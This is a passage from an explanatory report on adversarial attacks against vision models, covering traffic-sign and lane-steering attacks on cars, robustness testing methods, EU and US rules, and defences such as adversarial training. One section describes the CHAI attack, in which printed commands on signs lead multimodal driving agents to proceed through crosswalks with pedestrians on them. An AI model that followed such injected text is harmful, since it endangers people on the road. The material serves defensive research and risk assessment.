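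This makes a sign harder to hide. Suppose the car has *m* separate chances to recognise and store a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at chance *j* with probability *f*ⱼ. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, while a fake sign has to succeed only once:

chance of hiding a sign = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

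If a car has four chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 80% of the time at each chance succeeds overall 41% of the time, because it has to work all four times. A fake sign that works 20% of the time at each chance succeeds 59% of the time, because it has to work only once.

Wang and colleagues reprinted the three hiding attacks and measured them outdoors on research models, this time with full access to the models. They then used the formula to estimate how often each attack would work on a car with this kind of memory. The table compares these results with the original transfer rates and the tests on the four cars.

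| Method | Transfer rate in original paper | Successful combinations on cars | Average success per frame, white-box | Estimate with memory, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The estimates with memory are probably too low. The formula treats the chances of success at each moment as independent, but an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next, because the sign and the lighting are the same. The estimates also count an attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at the last moment. RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. A car at 30 mph that first recognised a stop sign 10 metres away could show it on the dashboard but probably couldn't stop in time.

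Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the real cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that two attacks fooled did have it. The attacks probably also failed because they transferred poorly from the public detectors.

The team did not test fake signs on the four cars. On research models, SIB's method for making fake signs had an estimated success rate of 64% with transfer and memory, compared with 12% for its hiding attack. The low success rate on the cars is therefore weak evidence that they would not detect signs that aren't there.

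### Phantom pedestrians and signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Nassi and colleagues tested whether driver-assistance systems react to flat pictures of people, cars and signs, which they call phantoms. An attacker can make these pictures without computing a pattern or knowing anything about the model. The detector recognises what the picture shows but does not distinguish it from the real thing.

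The researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph. The car braked to 14 mph. They report that other phantoms caused a car to steer into the oncoming lane and made the Mobileye 630, a camera-based driver-assistance system, issue warnings in response to fake signs.

In a later test, described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement. They played it on a campus road, using a 42-inch television in place of a digital billboard. Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The researchers report on their project page that a sign shown for 125 milliseconds was enough to trigger a stop.

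The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and a projected pedestrian has no depth for them to measure. Nassi and colleagues suspect, based on the car's behaviour, that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car reacts to an obstacle even if only the camera detects it.

Any designer who combines sensors faces a similar choice. If the car brakes when either the camera or the radar detects an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide a pedestrian, but can make the car brake with a phantom that fools only the camera. Requiring both sensors to detect the obstacle stops phantoms from working, but then an attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling just one sensor. Radar is also little help in checking signs, because it cannot read what is printed on them. A real billboard would even give the radar a solid object to detect.

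These tests used Tesla hardware from 2020 or earlier, so they don't establish how a current Tesla would react.

### Steering a car out of its lane

Lane-centring software finds the lane lines in the camera image and steers the car between them. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had already used white stickers to make Tesla Autopilot follow a false lane on a stretch of road without lane lines, according to *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020). Sato and colleagues attacked lane centring on roads with normal markings. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can install in many ordinary cars, and had full access to its code.

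Their attack uses a large grey patch, like a road repair, with a computed pattern that resembles dirt. The patch leaves the real lane lines visible. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can change, so at 45 mph one wrong frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The attack therefore has to work in many successive frames. Each small turn changes the camera's next image, so the researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict the later images while they computed the pattern.

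The researchers tested the patch on 80 scenarios based on recorded drives and counted an attack as successful if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time. The patch succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases and took 0.9 seconds or less on average. In a driving simulator, a patch 70 metres long made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

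The team also installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes placed just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the lane detection that the attack had corrupted. The Camry's own collision warning sounded in five runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency brakes never activated.

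However, the researchers fed the false lane positions from their simulation directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road, partly to avoid blocking it. They had tested printed patches only on a miniature road, where OpenPilot tried to steer 24.5° to the left instead of almost straight ahead. The Camry runs therefore tested what happens after an attack has fooled the lane detector, not whether a full-size patch would fool it. Cardboard also reflects radar much less than a car does, so the emergency brakes might have reacted to a real vehicle.

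Sato and colleagues suggest checking the camera's lane lines against a detailed map or lidar. Lidar measures distance with laser light and can also distinguish paint from asphalt by how they reflect it. Driverless taxis often had both detailed maps and lidar, but driver-assistance systems in private cars generally had neither at the time. A map check can also raise false alarms if the car misjudges its own position or the map is out of date.

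### Driving systems built on newer models

Some newer systems use a multimodal model to interpret the scene and choose a manoeuvre. These models also process text in the scene, so an attacker can put an instruction on a sign, like the text hidden in medical images. In an attack called CHAI, researchers printed commands such as "Proceed" and "Turn left" on signs and varied the wording, colour and position to find the most effective ones. heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* describes tests on agents built on GPT-4o and the public model InternVL.

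A "Proceed" sign could make a driving model continue through a crosswalk with people on it, according to The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026). The Decoder reports that the text could override safety considerations even when the model recognised the pedestrians. More accurate detection alone would not fix this, because the error is in how the model uses what it detects. The researchers tested the attack in simulation and with small robotic vehicles in university corridors, not on production cars.

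Other studies measure only what a multimodal model reports about a scene. *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) found that patches reduced pedestrian detection by 71.1 percentage points. *PhysPatch* (2025) tested general-purpose models on 992 street images and excluded models built for driving as too specialised, so its results are weak evidence about driving software.

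*Off the Rails* (2026) attacked networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. On one recorded drive, a patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%, but never made them leave the road or drive the wrong way. Over a larger set of drives, one planner came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%.

*AD²* (2026) reports that tests in which the car's movements change what its camera sees next are still rare. In its own simulated tests of this kind, altering only some of the frames made driving significantly worse. *Beyond Crash* (2026) also includes a physical test with two small model vehicles on indoor tracks. The vehicle in front displays changing patterns on a phone to lead the one behind to a place the attacker has chosen.

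### What a laboratory success rate predicts

Success rates on research models did not predict which attacks worked best on real cars. FTE had the highest transfer rate in the original papers, 89.8%, but failed on every car. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but one version of it worked three times out of three on one car. These results are a good reason not to rely on the ranking from research models, but with only two successful combinations, they don't prove that it is reversed.

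Laboratory results are more informative when the tested model is the one used in the product. Sato and colleagues attacked the software that OpenPilot users run, and its behaviour in the simulator matched their calculations. They could not test whether the patch would also work on closed systems such as Tesla's.

For a known model, the success rate at each distance is more useful than the average. A hiding attack that fails at 40 metres gives the car time to stop, but one that fails only at 5 metres may not. A fake sign may need to work reliably at only one distance. Predicting a crash also requires knowing how the planner handles the error, whether the brakes respond and how quickly the driver takes over. Tests on separate images don't measure any of these.

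## How is the risk assessed before a system is used?

To find out whether forgers can fool its check reader, a bank has to attack its own system under the conditions a forger would face, then work out what a successful attack would cost. The model's accuracy on ordinary checks doesn't measure this risk, and a published success rate against a different system is a poor substitute for the test.

### From a harm to a cost

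The assessment starts with a specific harm, because the general risk that someone could fool the model applies to nearly every model. For mobile deposits, the harm might be that the bank credits an account with more than the check is worth. For a robot arm, it might be that the arm hits a person rather than just failing its task.

The next step is to write down what the attacker can know, reach and change. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a developer might hope to keep secret: the model's design and weights, its training method and data, and any random choices it makes while running. The developer may also block queries or return only the final answer. They argue that a convincing test should at least assume the attacker knows the design and training method and can send queries. They also reject limits on computing time,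 because slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust.

When a bank tests its system, it can reasonably assume that a forger is bound by the limits the bank enforces. If the bank locks an account after three rejected deposits, the forger gets three tries per account, but may have several accounts. The test should not limit what the forger does at home with a similar model, because the bank cannot control that.

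The perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker is assumed to make, depends on how the system will be used. A limit of 8/255 per pixel makes sense if a person will look at the image and might notice a larger change. If nobody looks at deposited checks, a forger has no reason to stay within that limit. At an unattended payment terminal, the attacker is limited only by what a person can wear or hold up to the camera.

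The tester then attacks the whole system, because the steps around the model can block an attack or make it worse. The steps described earlier include converting checks to black and white, checking liveness before matching a face, and storing the signs a car has detected. Developing an attack on the complete system may be too slow, so testers often develop it on the model alone and then test the finished images or objects on the complete system. They also need a harmless control, such as a random pattern of the same size.

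The last step is to estimate the consequences. Suppose 2% of altered checks get past the reader, and later fraud controls stop 70% of those. Then 0.6% of attempts succeed, and 1,000 attempts at $2,000 each would cost the bank about $12,000. A laboratory can measure the 2%, and the bank's records may supply the 70%. No test supplies the number of attempts, which also depends on whether the attack succeeds, because criminals repeat methods that work.

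An average cost is less useful when a single successful attack could kill someone. In that case, the assessor has to find out whether another safeguard, such as a limit on a robot's force, would prevent the harm even if the attack worked.

### Three ways to measure robustness

Suppose a model reads 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it misread 450 of those 900. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still gets right under attack, is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if the tester counts only images the model had read correctly before the attack. It is 55% if every wrong answer counts, including the 100 images the model misread without an attack. Curl and colleagues counted every wrong answer in their study of medical images.

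A low attack success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. Robust accuracy has the same problem. A stronger attack can only lower it, so the measured value is an upper limit on the true value. The measurement also applies only to the attack budget tested. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone adds a patch.

A proof instead gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. For some networks, a program can calculate a range for each answer that contains every score the network could give that answer on any image within the budget. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, no attack within that budget can change the result. The share of test images with such a proof is the lower limit.

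For one network that reads handwritten digits, the upper and lower limits on accuracy under attack are nearly equal. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked it by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it still read 93.96% of the test images correctly. Its developers had proved that it would read at least 93.32% correctly under any attack of that size. The gap is 64 of the 10,000 test images, for which it is not known whether such an attack could succeed.

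Such a network could still be unsafe for reading checks. Switching a pixel from black to white changes it by 1, so the proof doesn't cover the attack that worked on commercial check software. The proof also applies only to the network, and an attacker might target the program that finds and cuts out the digits. On the other hand, an image without a proof may still be safe, because the calculated range is often wider than the true one.

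### Attacks designed for the defence

Measured robust accuracy is most misleading when a defence disrupts the test instead of fixing the weakness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined this problem in nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless to an attacker even though images that fooled the model still existed.

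One of these defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the markings on a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it cannot make progress, even though a change from 0.69 to 0.71 would alter the row.

The team got around this by running the defended model normally to get its output, then calculating the gradient with a smooth approximation of the thermometer step. Some other defences clean up the image, for example by compressing it, but the result is so close to the original that the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step weren't there. Against defences that make random changes, the team averaged the gradient over many random draws, as Athalye had done to make the turtle fool the classifier from different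 angles.

These adaptive attacks, each designed for the defence it targeted, broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. In its developers' test, the thermometer defence kept 50% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, but the new attack reduced this to zero. Accuracy also fell from 32.8% to zero for a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

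The two defences that did not obscure their gradients were as robust as their developers had reported. Both trained the network on attacked images, and the stronger one kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. Adding the thermometer step to this kind of training made the network less robust. The developers had measured 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%. The network had been trained against a weak attack and could resist few others.

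Ordinary test results often contain signs that an attack has got stuck:

- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient does not.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

The thermometer defence showed the second sign. Adversarial images made using another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' direct attack lowered it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can use those images too, so the direct attack was not the strongest available.

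Developers can also overestimate their defences even when they test them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around 13 published defences whose developers had tried such attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this conclusion by measuring whether language models can write attacks on published image defences without help. If they can, both developers testing a defence and attackers trying to break it will be able to get tailored attacks with little effort.

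### The AutoAttack test suite

Many errors in robustness tests come from simple mistakes, such as a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid such mistakes by running four attacks with fixed settings, so that the result depends less on the tester's skill.

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. They start with large steps and check their progress at set points. If progress has stalled, they halve the step and return to the best image found so far. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes instead of using gradients, and stops after 5,000 queries.

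The two gradient versions differ in what they try to increase. One uses the usual loss, which can fail when a model is extremely confident. Suppose a model gives its top three answers scores of 10, 8 and 5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no decision, but the top answer now leads by 200 points. The computer rounds its confidence to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. The other version is based on a ratio:

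(right answer's score − best wrong answer's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If a model gives three answers scores of 10, 8 and 5, and the first answer is right, the ratio is (10 − 8) / (10 − 5), or 0.4. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives (1,000 − 800) / (1,000 − 500), which is also 0.4, so inflating the scores alone can't hide the model's gradient. The attack lowers the ratio until it is negative, which happens when a wrong answer has the highest score.

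AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misread if any of them succeeds. This matters because relying on a single attack can overstate a model's robustness. One defended model classified 79.28% of clean images correctly, and the third attack did not lower this figure. Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and the four together reduced it to 18.50%, whereas the developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

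Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 models from published papers and tested defences that use randomness separately. For all but one of the 49, they found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of these. For one digit reader, robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" recommends AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as a minimum test for any new defence. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses it as its standard test. AutoAttack covers small changes to digital images, so it doesn't measure the effect of a printed patch or a pair of glasses. A defence may also withstand all four attacks and still fail against one designed to defeat it.

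### What can repeated tests prove?

Engineers often show that a failure is rare by running many tests without seeing one. If a system fails at random with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million, this chance must be at most 5% when *p* is exactly one in a million:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is about 3 million. A camera taking 30 images per second would record that many in about 28 hours, but successive frames are nearly identical, so they wouldn't count as independent tests.

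Even 3 million independent tests would not measure the risk from images that an attacker chooses, because the calculation assumes that the test images come from the same mix as the images the system receives in use.

Probability is still useful for estimating what repeated attempts could achieve. In the test on commercial check software, 17.1% of altered checks produced a matching wrong amount. If each attempt succeeds independently with that probability, the chance of at least one success in ten is

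1 − (1 − 0.171)¹⁰ ≈ 0.85

or about 85%. Independence could fail in either direction. If a forger submits the same image ten times and the software always gives the same answer, the chance stays at 17.1%. The bank may also block the account after the first failure. On the other hand, a forger with a copy of the software can test the checks at home and submit only those that work, which could make the first attempt almost certain to get past the reader. A forger who learns from each rejection could also do better than 85%.

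### Comparing attacked networks with safety standards

Engineering standards for equipment that could kill someone allow only extremely low failure rates. In 2023, researchers compared image classifiers with such limits, using two small image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They took one failure per million seconds (about 12 days) as the limit where there is any risk of harm, and one per billion seconds (about 32 years) where lives are at stake. Proving such rates with ordinary tests would take between 10 million and a trillion samples, so they proposed estimating the worst case with attacks, which is less demanding.

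The researchers tested hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences on 100 images each, and divided the number of errors by the computing time. The worst-case rate was roughly one failure every ten seconds for the digits and 100 per second for the objects. No defence worked against every attack, and every defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The researchers estimated that even without an attack, the failure rate would be about one per 10,000 seconds, which is 100 times the looser limit.

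The gap is so large that small errors in the method would not change the conclusion that these networks fail the limits. But the attacked rates don't predict how often accidents would happen. The researchers acknowledge that a faster computer makes more errors per second simply because it processes more images. The attacked rate also assumes that every image is an attack. The researchers argue that dust, glare or a faulty sensor could produce similar errors by accident, which makes the attacked rate a worst case for ordinary use. However, random disturbances rarely match a computed one, so the true rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

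### What do the rules require?

As of December 2026, several laws and guidelines mention adversarial inputs, but most let the manufacturer choose the test. The most detailed test methods are for biometric systems, and they cover masks, photos and injected video more than computed changes to pixels.

The EU's AI Act covers adversarial examples in its rules for "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect safety or rights. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not set a budget, an attack or a minimum score. Manufacturers must publish accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't specifically require them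 to include robust accuracy. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

The article also covers errors and faults in one paragraph and deliberate attacks in another, though machine-learning researchers often study the two problems together. Nolte et al. (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those used in research, to help the people writing standards.

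A draft European standard, prEN 18282, may fill some of the gaps. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, it mentions adversarial examples and is meant to provide objective criteria for judging technical protections. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) notice lists a public consultation from 15 May to 14 July 2026.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet, partly because such standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. A system on the market before its date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public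 authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can limit the use of Article 15 for products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection.

Many of the payment systems in this report probably fall outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses, *Annex III*, includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a bank's check of a selfie against the customer's identity document. A shop terminal that searches among many enrolled customers is less clear, but it would probably fall outside the list too, because remote identification means identifying people without their active involvement. In a similar example, where cameras in a corridor recognise people who registered to enter a stadium, the European Commission considers that these people actively participate. Reading the amount on a check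 is not on the list either. Banks still have to follow other rules on security and fraud.

The Digital Omnibus moved robots and other machinery to a part of the Act where Article 15 does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that serves as a safety component or is itself a high-risk machine. A part counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its maker did not intend it to have a safety function. This could include a vision model that guides a powerful robot arm near workers.

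Under UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU applies to new vehicles, car manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" testing before approval. They choose the tests and must justify them to the approval authority. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but misjudges a scene, such as a sign half covered in snow. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so a manufacturer could follow it carefully without testing a sticker designed to stop the system from recognising a sign.

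In the US, makers of medical devices with software that can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The agency's cybersecurity guidance recommends modelling possible threats and having testers try to break into the device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists "model evasion", in which an attacker alters inputs to cause a wrong classification, among the threats to consider. These documents recommend types of testing but don't set a limit on how much testers may alter an input or a minimum accuracy on altered inputs. A manufacturer could therefore test the diagnostic model much less thoroughly than the network connection.

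NIST's 2025 taxonomy is a voluntary reference for describing attacks and does not prescribe a test. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For models that classify or predict, the main groups are evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative models, it adds misuse, in which someone gets around the model's restrictions, and also covers prompt injection. An assessor describing the attacker can use these categories to check for missing routes of attack.

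Biometric test methods are more specific. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard behind the liveness error rates described earlier, sets out how a laboratory should test a system with fakes and report the results for each type. The standard sets no pass mark, but certification schemes such as the FIDO Alliance's do. A European specification published in 2024, CEN/TS 18099, describes how to test defences against injected images and video. A certificate covers only the types of attack that the laboratory tried, so a bank worried about patterned glasses has to check whether the laboratory tested them.

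## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences in 2018, and the one that held up best was adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. It has since become the most widely studied defence against small pixel changes. It makes a network much harder to fool when the changes are no larger than those used in training. However, it also makes the network less accurate on ordinary images, and the protection often doesn't extend to other kinds of attack.

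### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it low on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a problem with two levels:

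minimise over *θ*: average over (*x*, *y*) of [maximum over *δ* of *J*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)]

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and *δ* for a change within the budget. Maximising over *δ* inside the brackets is the attack, and minimising over *θ* outside them is the training.

In adversarial training, the program might start with a photo of a horse and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel. It makes a random change within that limit, then runs ten steps of projected gradient descent, with a step size of 2/255, to raise the loss. Next, it calculates how each weight affects the loss on the altered photo, which is still labelled "horse", and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. It computes new attacks against the updated weights for the next batch of photos.

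A round of training with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary round. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of photos only 32 pixels wide.

The theory of non-robust features may explain why accuracy falls. Adversarial training discourages the network from using these features, which make it vulnerable to attack but also help it classify ordinary images.

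*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 published models. On CIFAR-10, models that resist changes of up to 8/255 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, the average loss was 8.5 points for models that resist changes of up to 4/255. The comparison is approximate because Bunzel took the undefended networks' accuracy from published sources instead of retraining the networks.

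Whether a defence is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. The defended CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 53.4% under attack. Suppose an undefended network gets 95.1% of ordinary images right and no attacked ones. If every error is equally harmful, the defended network does better overall only when more than about 12% of images are attacks. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about 0.14%. A hospital that receives almost no altered scans could therefore harm more patients than it protects by choosing the more robust model.

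Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) measured how well defended networks resisted attacks not used in their training. An undefended network scored 14.0 on the paper's summary measure, where higher is better. A network trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel scored 31.8, and one trained on attacks that limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images scored 50.5.

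Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling some ordinary disturbances, such as fog. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that an undefended network correctly classified 74.4% of small photos with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helped on average across many types of disturbance, but a developer of driving software would need to test fog separately.

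### How far have the standings moved?

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The table compares its leading model on each of two tests with an undefended network.

| Test and budget per pixel | Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leading model | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78 | 0 |
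| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leading model | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended | 76.52 | 0 |

The leading defended ImageNet model is more accurate on ordinary images than the undefended one only because its design is newer. The best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison reached 91.0% accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, a model published in 2018 had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. By November 2020, the best model on RobustBench had reached 65.87%, and the next four years added less than eight points. On ImageNet, the best listed model from 2020 reached 38.14%, more than 21 points below the present leader. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 in the RobustBench ranking.

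Some results outside the ranking are higher. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a very large model reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Its robust accuracy was only 46.7% when the limit applied to the sum of the pixel changes instead of the largest one. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

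Some of the progress on these tests may not carry over to new images. Many leading models train on synthetic images, and *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that some of these closely resemble the test images. Training on only the 1% most similar to the test images could give about the same robustness as training on the whole synthetic set.

More computing power alone is unlikely to eliminate errors on attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from the trend across their networks that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer looked like the object on the label. To get a perfect score, a model would therefore have to give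 some labels that people reject.

Even the leading ImageNet model fails on about 40% of images under attack, and an attacker who can choose which image to alter needs only one of those failures.

### A guarantee from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead of a test result. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe it, a program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. It then calculates a radius, *R*, within which no change to the original image can alter the majority:

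*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

The noise has standard deviation *σ*. The most common answer has a share *p*₁ of the votes, and the runner-up has *p*₂. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The network labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and the other 10% "speed limit". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

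*R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

The guarantee works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a change of size 0.32 lowers the share of copies classified as "stop sign" from 90% to 74%, and a change of size 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

The radius is an L2, or straight-line, distance. A change of size 0.64 could shift 1,000 pixel values by about 5 steps out of 255, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by less than half a step. The guarantee wouldn't cover even one flipped pixel in the attack on check software.

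The program can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it estimates the shares from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and a cautious estimate of the leading share, which left at most a 0.1% chance of stating too large a radius. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. With 100 copies, the program took 0.15 seconds to return an answer without a radius, but it gave no answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can push an image towards a tie, which could block a genuine payment or leave a robot without an answer.

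Noise also makes the images harder to classify. At the best noise level for a radius of 0.5, the smoothed network classified 67% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and had a guarantee at that radius for 49%. At the best level for a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

### Guarantees against patches

Certified patch defences assume a maximum patch size and prove that no pattern of that size can change the answer, wherever it appears.

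One method classifies the picture many times, each time showing the network only a narrow vertical band, and takes a vote. Suppose the picture has 224 columns and a band 20 columns wide starts at each one, with the last bands wrapping around the edge. An adversarial patch 30 columns wide touches 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 bands. At worst, all 49 switch from the right answer to the runner-up, and each switch cuts the lead by two votes. If the right answer leads by more than 98 votes, for example by 165 to 59, no patch of this width can change the result.

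However, a network often can't recognise an object from a narrow strip. Another method keeps most of the picture visible by making many copies, each with a blank square in a different position, chosen so that at least one square hides the whole patch. If the network's answers for the copies disagree, the program adds a second square to each copy. If the first square hides the patch, the answer should stay the same wherever the second one goes. If the patch is still visible and causes a wrong answer, some position of the second square will hide it and expose the error.

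The guarantee holds only for pictures that the network would classify correctly without a patch under every pair of squares, and 36 positions give 630 pairs. A square large enough to hide patterned glasses would also hide the eyes, which a face matcher needs, and a square placed over a scan could hide a small tumour.

These methods suit models that choose among a few labels. A robot's model instead outputs movements, so small differences between reasonable movements could split the vote. The proof also fails if the attacker uses several patches or a larger patch than the designer assumed.

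### Cleaning the image or detecting the attack

Cleaning an image before the model reads it takes little computation and usually requires no retraining. Results are mixed even when attackers haven't adapted to the defence. Compression only slightly weakened Qian and Kang's attack on a shopping agent. Shrinking the page stopped most of the watermark attacks by Han, Dang and colleagues, but fewer of those designed to work at several sizes.

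Croce and colleagues exclude from their ranking defences that rely on random choices, flat gradients or a search at the time of use, because these often obscure the gradient without fixing the weakness. They make an exception for methods with a proof, such as randomised smoothing.

A detector leaves the image as it is and tries to reject altered ones. If the attacker knows the detector, they can include it in the search:

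minimise over *δ*: *J*(*x* + *δ*, *y*ₜ) + *λ* · *D*(*x* + *δ*)

Here *y*ₜ is the wrong label the attacker wants, *D* is the detector's suspicion score and *λ* sets how much avoiding detection matters. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues attacked a face matcher and a liveness model together in much the same way. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

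### A detector for radiological images

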